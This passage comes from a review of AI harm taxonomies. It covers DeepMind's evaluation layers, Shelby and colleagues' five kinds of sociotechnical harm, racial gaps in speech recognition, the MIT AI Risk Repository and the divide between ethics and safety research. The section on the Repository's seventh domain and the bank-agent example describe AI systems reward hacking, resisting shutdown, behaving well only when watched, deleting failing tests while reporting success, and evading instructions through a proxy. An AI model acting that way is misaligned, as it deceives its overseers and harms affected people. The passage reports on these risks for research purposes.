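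The argument about repetition seems right almost by definition, since no single reply contains the pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawsuits over AI companions and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, which are reasons to investigate but don't show how common such harms are. They also leave room for simpler tests, because once experiments have linked a behaviour to an effect on people, developers can test for that behaviour without repeating the experiment each time.

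### Who should test for effects on society

Weidinger and colleagues think evaluation at the third layer can begin before release, even though researchers can observe harms to society, such as a loss of public trust, only after deployment. Those harms take time and many users to appear. Before release, researchers can compare a model's abilities with the tasks that make up a job, or study the effects of similar technologies. A company can also release a system in stages, perhaps starting with one hospital where observers watch how care changes.

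These methods provide weaker evidence. Researchers who know that a model can do half of a nurse's paperwork still don't know whether the hospital will employ fewer nurses or give them more time with patients. A pilot can mislead too, since an effect in one workplace may vanish once every competitor has the same system. Researchers would also learn little from a hospital pilot about people who ask for medical advice at home, with no professional to catch a mistake.

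Weidinger and colleagues therefore divide the work. Model developers have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and companies that build products with a model have the main responsibility for testing human interaction. A company that does both is responsible for both kinds of test. Governments, civil society groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they have expertise in fields such as public health and can follow effects for years.

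This division makes sense in terms of expertise, but it also suits a developer like DeepMind because it assigns outsiders the layer with the fewest existing tests. Outsiders often lack the data they need for such testing. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that product developers may have exclusive access to records of how people use a system. Reuel and colleagues found a similar problem in assessing environmental impact. One interviewee told them that some computing providers won't reveal even a data centre's zip code.

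The objection is therefore a good reason not to require developers to finish measuring social effects before release. But they should still make forecasts, decide what would justify withdrawing the system, and arrange for outsiders to see usage data in a form that protects privacy. Without such data, a health agency that noticed more bleeding among patients on warfarin would struggle to find out how many of them had asked a chatbot about ibuprofen.

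## Five kinds of sociotechnical harm

Suppose a shop's software infers from some customers' purchases that they are pregnant and sends them an advertisement for maternity clothes. One customer finds it useful. It upsets another, who has just had a miscarriage. A third is a teenager who lives with her father, and he sees the advertisement before she has decided whether to tell him. Much of the harm to her depends on how he reacts, because she relies on him for a home and money.

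Shelby and colleagues quote real accounts that resemble the second and third cases. Testing the software alone would not reveal any difference between the three customers, because each gets the same advertisement. This kind of harm is sociotechnical, meaning it arises from a technical system and the social setting in which people use it. Better software doesn't necessarily prevent it. For example, a more accurate model would reveal more pregnancies to fathers.

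DeepMind's 2023 revision also took a sociotechnical approach to testing, but its categories came from a list of what language models might do. Shelby and colleagues started from harms that researchers had already described in any kind of technology. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, so a developer's employees had a large part in this list too, although most of its source material came from outside the company.

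### How 172 sources became five headings

The literature search, which began in February 2022, produced 172 sources. Two researchers independently read them and recorded how each one described harm, giving every new kind of harm its own label. The team stopped looking for sources when further reading produced no new themes. About 80% of the sources described more than one type of harm.

The team then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and clustered the rest by context. For example, online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent went into a cluster about hate, harassment and violence. If authors cited one term in a cluster much more often than the others, that term became the heading. The team went through this process three times, designing the taxonomy mainly for practitioners who knew little about harms.

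| Kind of harm | How it arises | Subtypes | Initial codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Inputs and outputs reflect beliefs that rank social groups | Six, borrowed from research on image tagging | 14 |
| Allocative | A system distributes information, opportunities or resources unequally | Opportunity loss; economic loss | 11 |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | 10 |
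| Interpersonal | A system's features damage relations between people or communities | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violation | 66 |
| Societal | Systems affect institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Information; cultural; political and civic; macro socio-economic; environmental | 68 |

About four fifths of the 169 codes belong to the last two kinds. Each code is a distinct description of harm, so this share doesn't show how common the harms are. The imbalance probably arose because researchers already largely agreed on names for the first three kinds, and Shelby and colleagues deliberately kept those names. The other two kinds took shape during the sorting and seem to have collected much of what was left. Subtypes in the first three rows average about three codes each, compared with about fifteen in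 the last two. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) describes the two additions as coarse, which seems fair.

The two allocative subtypes are close to the 2017 idea. Opportunity loss occurs, for example, when advertisers use race to decide who sees an ad for a flat. Economic loss is directly financial, as when a pricing algorithm consistently shows some people higher prices for the same product.

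### Quality-of-service harm and speech recognition

Speech recognition provides unusually clear evidence of quality-of-service harm. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They compared the software's transcripts with transcripts by human experts and calculated the word error rate,

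WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. If someone says "remind me to call the clinic at nine" and the software ends the sentence with "and mine", two of the eight words are wrong and the rate is 0.25.

Averaged over the five systems, the rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These averages understate the difference in practice. If a transcript with a rate above 0.5 counts as unusable, 23% of recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of recordings of white speakers.

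Koenecke and colleagues' tests suggest that the gap comes from the acoustic models, the parts of the systems that interpret sound. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Vocabulary and grammar did not explain it. The systems' vocabularies included 98–99% of the words that either group used, and three public language models predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, although they did worse on some features of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". Koenecke and colleagues recommend training on more varied speech.

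Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied how speech recognition errors affect African American users. Shelby and colleagues take all three of their examples of quality-of-service harm from that study. One user felt excluded by having to change "who I am, just to talk to technology", which is alienation. Another spoke differently to get a clear response, which is increased labour. A third found that the software had conveyed the opposite of the intended message and wasted a lot of somebody else's time, which is a loss of service. A company that measured only how often people eventually got a usable transcript would miss the extra work they did to get it.

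The figures of 0.35 and 0.19 describe systems from before 2020, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers still had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every model. The most accurate model got 8.45% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.79% of white speakers' words. With Whisper-large-v3, the rates for the two groups were too close to establish a difference. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers across four commercial systems, though IBM's system had an error rate of 21% for both groups.

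Whether the harm has shrunk depends partly on the subtype. In the 2020 study, the software made about 16 more errors per hundred words for Black speakers than for white speakers. With the most accurate model of 2026, the difference was about six, so Black speakers have less extra work. But their error rate was 1.8 times that of white speakers in the older study and 3.0 times in the newer one, and someone who sees the software work almost perfectly for other people may feel no less excluded. The comparison is rough because the older study used interviews, which are harder to transcribe than the sentences read aloud in the newer one.

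### Interpersonal harms

The word "interpersonal" is somewhat misleading, because Shelby and colleagues also apply it to relations between people and institutions and to damage to a person's sense of self.

Loss of agency or control includes being profiled by an algorithm with no good way to contest the result. It also includes smaller intrusions. In one account, a photo app unexpectedly showed a user a picture of their dead mother, which distracted them for the rest of their time at work.

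Technology-facilitated violence means harassment or abuse that a system's features make possible. In one case, a woman had left a controlling partner, who then began to appear wherever she went. Her car's air conditioning later kept turning off while she was driving, and the car company's support staff found that a second person was connected to the car through its app. The app could allow this without malfunctioning. This subtype also includes sexual images made with generative AI without the consent of the person shown.

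Diminished health and well-being covers distress, emotional manipulation, misgendering, damage to reputation, wrong inferences about health, and collisions. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, that therefore counts as an interpersonal harm, though the heading doesn't make this obvious. Abercrombie and colleagues' later taxonomy is clearer on this point because, as *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) notes, it has categories for physical and psychological harm.

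Privacy violations include collecting data without consent, moving it from one setting to another, and inferring more than people have chosen to disclose. False inferences about people clearly count too, although they fitted badly under DeepMind's information hazards.

Published measures cover some of these harms much better than others. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) sorts 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics under the five kinds. Interpersonal harm had the most, with 231, nearly half of them for privacy. None of the 791 measured technology-facilitated violence. The search ended in February 2024, so newer measures may exist, but until then a developer who relied on published metrics would have had no measure for the harm to the woman in the car.

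### Societal harms

Societal harms are often indirect and build up over time, so they may not come from any single failure. For example, a chatbot that gives one voter the wrong election date may keep that person from voting, but if it gives everyone in a district the same wrong date, it may change who wins.

This example is partly an information harm, a subtype that covers misinformation, disinformation and true information that someone shares to hurt others. The subtype also covers a slower effect, in which generated text repeats dominant views until other ways of understanding a subject disappear from sight. Cultural harms include damage to shared values and the spread of false ideas about a culture. For example, Shelby and colleagues quote someone who objected that an image search for "thug" returned mostly Black men and that this hurt Black families.

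Political and civic harms include election interference, wrongful arrests, errors in court transcripts, and censorship. DeepMind dropped censorship from its own taxonomy in the 2023 revision.

Macro socio-economic harms include unemployment, sudden crashes in financial markets, and exploitative labour and unethical data collection during a system's development. Environmental harms cover the technology's whole life, from mining through use to waste, and include the energy used to train models. The taxonomy therefore includes training-stage harms, which DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy excluded. Including them makes the categories broader than Shelby and colleagues' own definition of harm.

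Rismani and colleagues classified 205 measures under societal harm, but none covers cultural, socio-economic or political harm. About two thirds measure transparency, such as how well users understand a model's decisions, and others cover energy and emissions.

### Sorting by effect

Shelby and colleagues classify harms by who suffers and on what scale, from one person to a whole society, whereas a taxonomy organised by model behaviour starts with an output or a failure, such as a leak or a false statement. The user's intention therefore matters less. A false article is an information harm in their taxonomy whatever the user intended, while DeepMind's classification of it depended on that intention.

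Sorting by effect also lets the scheme cover products that contain several models. A social media company may use one model to rank posts, another to remove abuse and a third to write summaries. A teenager who feels worse after an evening on the site can't tell which model was responsible, but the harm still counts. Other researchers have also reused the scheme for newer systems. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* repeats its allocative and quality-of-service subtypes in guidance on generative AI, and *Back to the Communities* (2025) uses the five kinds to discuss how image generators misrepresent cultures.

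The drawback is that the categories give little information about causes. An engineer can learn from the category "increased labour" that some users have to work harder, but Koenecke and colleagues needed separate experiments to trace the problem to acoustic models. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that taxonomies of particular models are more useful to someone who works on a single model.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tested whether the same fault harms people differently according to their position. They gave 251 students short scenarios about biased software for medical diagnosis or hiring, and asked them to choose up to two harms from Shelby and colleagues' list. In one scenario, a diagnostic model was too simple for its task. Of the students asked about the patient, 80% chose diminished health and well-being. The most common choice was stereotyping for patients as a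 social group, and loss of service or benefit for the developer.

Each story got only about 16 responses, and the students were judging imaginary cases, so the results show what people expect rather than what happens to patients. Some students also applied a category beyond its literal meaning. For the healthcare institution in the same story, 68% chose diminished health and well-being, which Tantalaki and colleagues interpret as damage to its reputation. They left out societal harms because these are too diffuse to attribute to a particular decision in a system's development.

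### Gaps in the sources and in the imagination

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on academic work in English, which favours Western perspectives and omits much of what community groups have reported. The effect is visible in speech recognition. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a system may not offer Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. Without a transcript, researchers can't calculate a word error rate. The taxonomy can include this case, because loss of service can be total. But a researcher who followed the American studies would measure only the languages that a company had chosen to support.

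They also describe a paradox in which a list helps people look beyond their own experience but can stop them from imagining harms that are not on it. In the ECHO study, for example, students could choose only from the list or answer "none". *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) used the scheme more freely. It took 26 categories from four papers, including Shelby and colleagues', and then merged, removed or added categories to suit websites that people build by giving instructions to an AI.

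Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, started from the same taxonomy and DeepMind's 2023 revision to classify 1,331 reported incidents involving children. In a trial round, they found that the general harm types could not cover sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use or dependency without losing something important, so they added these as separate types. This shows that people can still find new harms when they start from an existing list. However, they made most of their changes at the lower level and largely kept the structure of the broad categories, where one would expect a borrowed list to influence the results most.

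### Overlapping categories

Shelby and colleagues warn that the categories have grey areas and that one system may do several kinds of harm. The speech-recognition gap can cause three. A user who has to repeat herself suffers a quality-of-service harm. If an employer uses the software to assess video applications, she may miss out on a job, which is an allocative harm. If a court uses it, a wrong transcript is a civic harm.

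*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* suggests a partial way to separate the first two. Both put a social hierarchy into practice, but poor service often does so as soon as the system produces its output. A lost job usually comes later, after somebody acts on the transcript.

Timing does not resolve every overlap. Shelby and colleagues use harm to artists from generated work as their example of economic loss, an allocative harm, and list it again under macro socio-economic harms, citing the same DeepMind paper both times. The first placement also fits poorly with their account of allocative harm, which concerns resources withheld from historically marginalised groups, because artists as such are not such a group.

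Jiao and colleagues classify another case differently from the original scheme, though both classifications are reasonable. Students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. Under Shelby and colleagues' scheme, this would count as technology-facilitated violence, an interpersonal harm. Jiao and colleagues classify it under representation and dignity, because the harm lies in how the pictures present the girls to others.

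Such overlaps matter little when a team uses the taxonomy to think of possible harms, since finding a harm twice is better than missing it. They matter much more when researchers count the measures for each type of harm. Rismani and colleagues assigned only 53 of their 791 measures to quality-of-service harm, but measures of differences between groups also appear under representational and allocative harm. The team chose between these categories by following the wording of the paper each measure came from. The small number may therefore result as much from authors' word choices as from neglect of the problem.

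Careful coders can still agree fairly often. On a sample of 150 incidents, Jiao and colleagues' coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The coders used an adapted version of the five categories, so agreement on the original five might be higher or lower.

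### No order of severity or likelihood

The taxonomy doesn't indicate which harms are worst or most probable. A car crash and an unwelcome advertisement after a miscarriage can both count as diminished health and well-being. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) makes the general point that a harm's category and severity are independent. In its example, a privacy harm may be a draft that someone can still delete or an irreversible disclosure to outsiders.

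Shelby and colleagues did not aim to rank harms, and they warn against using the taxonomy to calculate how much harm a system does. A fixed ranking of the subtypes would probably mislead, because severity depends on the use. The same transcription error is trivial in a shopping list and dangerous in a medical record. But developers still have to set priorities, and the lack of any ranking leaves the same gap that Khlaaf criticised in DeepMind's 2021 report.

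*AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes ranking harms by severity without assigning each an exact number. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, even if they cannot agree how much worse. This is a sensible addition for comparing single cases, but it is less helpful when likelihood matters, because a developer cannot tell from the order alone whether a thousand garbled text messages outweigh one wrong dose in a patient's record.

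## Later syntheses that added system failures and training-stage harms

By 2024 there were dozens of checklists of harms, and the same word could mean different things in different lists. "Privacy" might mean that a model doesn't leak its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. *The AI risk repository*, by Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere, collects risks from many of these lists in a public database and sorts them in two ways, by kind of harm and by cause.

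### How the Repository pooled 43 frameworks

In April 2024 the team searched a database of academic articles and seven preprint archives. The search, together with citations and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising records first. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they left 9,343 records unscreened. Stopping early can miss relevant papers. The software at first ranked one of four papers that the team already considered essential several thousand places down, though a different model then found it almost immediately. Slattery and colleagues read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The first version of the Repository contained 777 risks from those documents.

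The team sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They started from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, filed as many risks as they could under its headings, looked for themes among the leftovers, and revised the scheme until all the relevant risks fitted. Adapting an existing scheme is quicker than building categories from nothing, but they acknowledge that the starting scheme becomes a "lens" for everything that follows. The effect shows in the final scheme, where six of the seven domains closely match DeepMind's six risk areas.

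The most common leftover risks were of three kinds. The team put risks from attacks on AI systems into the privacy domain, which it renamed "privacy and security". It put failures of governance and reckless competition between developers into the socioeconomic domain. The third kind was a large group of risks in which the system itself fails or works against its users. These did not fit well into any of DeepMind's areas, partly because DeepMind had excluded risks that would need far more capable models, so the team added a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

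The table lists the seven domains and their 24 subdomains, with the share of documents that mention each. The shares come from the Repository's April 2025 version, which covered 65 documents.

| Domain | Documents | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (17%) |
| Privacy and security | 68% | Loss of privacy (59%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (37%) |
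| Misinformation | 46% | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of public information (16%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%); disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (40%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | Loss of human agency (33%); overreliance and unsafe use (32%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 76% | Concentration of power (41%); inequality and worse jobs (41%); environmental harm (38%); devaluation of human effort (35%); governance failure (30%); competitive dynamics (21%) |
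| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%); AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values (48%); lack of transparency (33%); dangerous capabilities (25%); multi-agent risks (5%); AI welfare and rights (3%) |

The categories also include topics missing from some earlier taxonomies. Surveillance and censorship, which DeepMind dropped in 2023, appear again under misuse, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments has its own heading.

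### What the seventh domain holds

The subdomain on AI systems that pursue their own goals is the Repository's category for misalignment. It covers reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. The frameworks in the database also describe systems that resist being shut down, acquire money or computing power because these help with almost any goal, or behave well only while somebody is watching. A model that deletes failing tests and reports success, which did not fit well in DeepMind's taxonomy, belongs here if training rewarded it for such reports.

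Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as hacking, manipulation and weapons development, which can cause harm through criminal use, misalignment or accident. Lack of capability or robustness covers systems that are unreliable, especially when conditions change. Lack of transparency covers decisions that nobody can explain, which makes it harder to correct errors and assign responsibility. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or by passing on each other's failures. AI welfare concerns harm to AI systems themselves, if some turn out to be sentient.

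Most entries in this mixed collection are hazards in the engineering sense, because an opaque or capable system has not yet hurt anyone. Some also overlap with other domains. For example, help with a chemical weapon could count as a dangerous capability or as misuse. In such cases, the team chooses the single most relevant subdomain.

The first domain has the opposite problem of grouping very different harms together. Its first subdomain covers both unfair outcomes and unfair portrayals, so a refused mortgage and a demeaning caption get the same label. This loses the distinction between allocative and representational harm. The inclusion rules may be partly responsible, because the team excluded frameworks that cover only one category of risk, and the most detailed work on representational harm is of that kind.

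### What the counts measure

Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository, described in its *Repository Update* (2025), came out in December 2025. It added nine frameworks, including one on robots and one on AI agents that do scientific research. The Repository now has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The 1,725 entries are not all distinct risks, because the team kept each source's own categories and wording. A risk that appears in 30 frameworks gets at least 30 entries. Counting risks rather than documents also changes which risks look prominent. In the April 2025 version, toxic content made up 8% of all risks and unfair discrimination 6%, but 63% of documents mentioned discrimination and 33% mentioned toxic content. This is probably because a few documents, such as lists of forbidden topics for chatbots, divide toxic content into many narrow categories.

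The share of documents is therefore the better measure of what earlier authors thought to include. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. In the latest version, multi-agent risks appear in 7% of documents and AI welfare in only two of the 74.

DeepMind's 2022 list of language model risks left out system safety, which appears in about three quarters of documents. The omission was less unusual than that figure implies. The figure includes plain unreliability, and misalignment, counted separately, appears in just under half. Only 13 of the 74 documents deal specifically with large language models.

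Slattery and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures likelihood or severity. A single researcher coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

### Sorting by cause

Some of the frameworks described causes, and the team could not fit these into domains of harm. A heading such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" gives no indication of who gets hurt. For these the team adapted Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. Yampolskiy had asked whether a system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the reason was somebody's purpose, a mistake, the environment or the system itself. Three rounds of revision turned this into three questions, with these results in the latest version:

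| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused the risk? | A human (38%); an AI system (42%); both together, or unclear (21%) |
| Was it the expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes, so intentional (35%); no, so unintentional (35%); unclear (the rest) |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment (13%); after deployment (62%); both, or unclear (25%) |

When a person uses a chatbot to write fake news for political gain, the risk has an intentional human cause and occurs after deployment. This combination was the most common in the April 2025 version, with 18% of risks. Unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment was second, with 15%. An example is a model repeating somebody's phone number from its training data. A developer's poor choice of training data would be an unintentional human cause before deployment. Users of the database can combine the two schemes, for instance to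 separate discrimination that begins in the training data from discrimination that appears in use.

The question about who caused a risk is the least reliable, because the answer depends on how an author describes an event. If a hiring model scores women lower, one author may write that its developers chose biased data, and another that the model ranked applicants unfairly. The coders followed the wording of each source, so the split of 42% to 38% reflects how authors describe risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies how people and systems interact, but they suggest that regulators could address the human share through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. The figures can't support that suggestion, because rewording a risk can move it from one share to the other.

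Of the risks researchers listed, 13% occurred before deployment and most occurred after release, even though several taxonomies had already added harm to data workers and damage from training.

### A taxonomy by stage

Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, devote much more space to the period before release. The team, mostly at the University of Texas at Austin, limited its review to text-only models with at least seven billion parameters. They searched nine academic search services for work from January 2021 to June 2025, reading each list of results until two successive pages contained nothing new and relevant. They found 1,986 records, added 24 hand-picked papers, and kept 200 papers. They also interviewed ten safety engineers and policymakers.

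| Stage | Subheadings |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Training data; environment and resources; labour and economic harms in development |
| Direct output | Representational harms; harmful content; quality and reliability |
| Misuse | Deliberately harmful content; deception; attacks on security and privacy |
| Society | Economic disruption; democratic and social harms; unequal power and access |
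| Downstream application | High-stakes decisions; education; professional and creative work |

The team searched for phrases that already belonged to headings of this kind, such as "ghost work" for labour harms before deployment and "stereotype amplification" for representational harms in output. The 200 papers could therefore provide evidence for the categories, but were unlikely to show that different categories would work better. Slattery and colleagues, by contrast, changed their headings when risks did not fit.

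The stage before deployment covers most of what DeepMind had excluded in 2022. Under labour, Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 450,000 people worldwide label data and rate answers, for a median of $2.10 an hour. They also cite research on symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress in workers who label graphic or hateful text so that models learn to refuse it. Under environment, they trace the supply chain back to cobalt mines. Shelby and colleagues and DeepMind's 2023 revision had already listed data work and environmental damage, but within broader categories.

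Chen and colleagues go further on training data, with a subheading that covers people who never agreed to have their words collected, authors whose work developers copied, and Indigenous communities whose shared knowledge developers took without permission. These people may have a complaint even if the finished model never repeats anything they wrote.

Some of the numbers need checking before reuse. Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters (training it further for a new task) emits about 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is close to the 552 tonnes DeepMind cited for training GPT-3, a larger model, from scratch. They also describe the MIT Repository as a collection of incidents, but it collects risks that other authors have listed.

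### Whether the stages are distinct

Some of Chen and colleagues' examples cross the boundaries between their categories. Their section on harms before deployment includes the water used to cool data centres while a model answers questions, which happens after deployment. The labelling of violent text also continues after release if a company keeps retraining its model on new examples.

A more basic difficulty is that the five headings do not all name stages. "Before deployment" is a period of time, but misuse depends on a person's intention, society on the scale of the effect, and downstream application on the product. One event can therefore fit several headings. If a propagandist asks a chatbot for a false story about a candidate and the story changes votes, the story is harmful content in a model's direct output, the request is misuse, and the effect on the election is a democratic harm.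 A translator's loss of work to a language model could fall under economic disruption or professional and creative work.

The Repository's causal scheme handles this better because it separates timing from intention. A coder can record that the propagandist acted on purpose and after deployment, and use the other scheme to record the kind of harm.

The stages are still useful for following one problem through a model's development and use, even though the headings overlap. A company may collect a woman's phone number without consent, the model may reveal it in reply to an innocent question, and a stalker may later extract it on purpose. The company could have left the number out of the training data, filtered it from the output or blocked the attack, and different staff would handle each of these.

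None of the fifteen subheadings covers misalignment. Both syntheses were meant to be comprehensive, but only one has a category for a model's own goals.

### Two fields with separate lists

The disagreement reflects a division between AI ethics researchers, who mostly study discrimination, privacy and accountability in systems already in use, and AI safety researchers, who mostly study how systems fail, escape control or acquire dangerous abilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from the two fields, published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conference, so the other 1,780 papers come from an earlier collection and from laboratories and individual researchers known for safety work.

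The study uses a separate list of risks for each field. The ethics list has 60 specific risks under the six areas of DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, which Kasirzadeh helped write. The safety list has 56 under eight headings (the text gives seven), including adversarial attacks, lack of monitoring and lack of control. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined.

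The most common risks differ sharply between the lists. "Bias in automated decision-making" received 843 assignments, more than any other ethics risk. The six kinds of malicious use on the ethics list received 33 in total, although malicious use is one of DeepMind's six areas. On the safety list, reward hacking received 97 and resistance to shutdown received 34. Many of the more common safety risks were ordinary engineering problems, such as poor modelling choices, which received 282.

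Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven areas of overlap:

- systems that nobody can explain;
- badly specified requirements;
- unreliable benchmarks;
- weak governance;
- undisclosed training data;
- data that changes after training;
- malicious use.

Researchers in the two fields often study the same topic for different reasons. An ethics researcher may study explanations of a model's decisions so that a rejected borrower can find out what to change, while a safety researcher may examine the model's internal workings to predict or control its behaviour.

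The study used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to assess whether the two fields discuss each other. The model read the full papers and scored them on two scales from 1 to 4. The first measured how directly a paper dealt with the other field's positions, and the second measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Both scores were low in 95.4% of papers. Among the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 worked on a joint problem, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

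The 95.4% figure shows that safety and ethics papers rarely discuss each other's field, but it does not show that they avoid each other's subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this group "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A researcher writing about noisy data may have had no reason to mention fairness research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had listed each field's remedies as well as its risks. Even in this group, 17% of the risks and remedies assigned to ethics papers came from the safety lists, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics lists.

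The scores are also uncertain. The authors' first ratings of a sample agreed only moderately with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for one scale and 0.38 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the authors read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Many such errors would probably leave the broad pattern unchanged, but they might change the exact numbers in the small groups.

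### One list or two

One reason to put misalignment in the same taxonomy as discrimination and privacy is to make the risks easier to compare. A company with ten safety researchers has to divide their time, and it can't weigh a risk that is missing from its list. Outsiders can also use a shared list to compare companies and governments. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to common categories, including AI risks.

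Safeguards against one harm can also interfere with safeguards against another. Filters against toxic language can make a model worse at handling text about minorities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Two teams working from separate lists of risks could therefore each fix their own problem while making the other team's worse.

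Discrimination and misalignment differ in both their evidence and their remedies. Researchers can count how often a hiring model rejects applicants with certain names, while the claim that a future system would seek power rests largely on theory, forecasts and experiments in artificial settings. A rejected applicant may need an explanation and a right of appeal, and people from the affected group may need a say in the system's design. Developers address misalignment by changing the rewards used in training, monitoring the system and restricting what it can do. If a taxonomy gives each problem one row, readers may conclude that the same staff could handle both with the same tests.

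Some ethics researchers add that attention is limited. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite papers arguing that a focus on future existential threats obscures harm present systems already do, and that fears of losing control assume abilities deployed systems often lack. The point about abilities dates from 2022 and has weakened as models have improved. The point about attention still has force, but separate lists would not end the competition for money and staff, and would only make it harder to see what each side was getting.

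Differences in evidence and remedies don't justify separate lists, because the older taxonomies already contain such differences. DeepMind's taxonomy includes both racist insults, which anyone can observe in a model's output, and changes to the labour market, which DeepMind could only anticipate. Some of the evidence on misalignment also comes from existing systems, where researchers can observe reward hacking. A single taxonomy could record the type of evidence and the available remedies for each entry.

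A better reason to treat misalignment differently is that it is a cause of harm, while discrimination and loss of privacy are harms to people. Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to reduce loan losses without using race, and the agent learns to get around the instruction by using applicants' addresses as a proxy for race. The agent is misaligned, and the rejected applicants suffer discrimination. A coder who must assign the case to one domain can record the misalignment or the discrimination, but not both.

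The Repository's two schemes nearly solve this, because a coder could file the case under discrimination and record its cause separately. But the causal scheme doesn't record whether the system's goal was the one its developers intended. "AI" and "intentional" together can describe both a system that someone programmed to deceive people and one that learned to deceive them against its developers' wishes. If the scheme recorded this difference, misalignment could move to the list of causes, and the list of harms would need a clear entry for people losing control of a system they depend on.

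## Taxonomies checked against incidents and users' reports

Most of the taxonomies so far list harms that researchers expected or had read about. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compare such lists with the warnings developers attach to their models, news reports of AI failures, and complaints on social media. They help show whether the categories cover the harms people experience, and which of the harms that DeepMind only anticipated in 2022 have since occurred.

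### Developers' warnings, researchers' lists and news reports

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Pooja Rao and colleagues, compares risks that developers report, risks that researchers describe, and harms that have occurred. The developers' risks come from model cards, the pages where people who share a model on the website Hugging Face describe what it does and where it fails. The researchers' risks come from a version of the MIT Repository with 967 entries. The harms come from the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors group news reports about the same event. The database held 869 incidents in January 2025.

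Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024 and found that only 9,668, about 2%, named an actual risk. Although 64,116 cards had a section on risks, developers had left the template's request for information unanswered in 52,983 of them. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from those 9,668 cards. Developers often copy one another's cards, so the team removed repetitions, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

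GPT-4o also sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the Repository's seven domains. For the researchers' risks, the team kept the labels the Repository's coders had assigned.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | See the row above | 24% |
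| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
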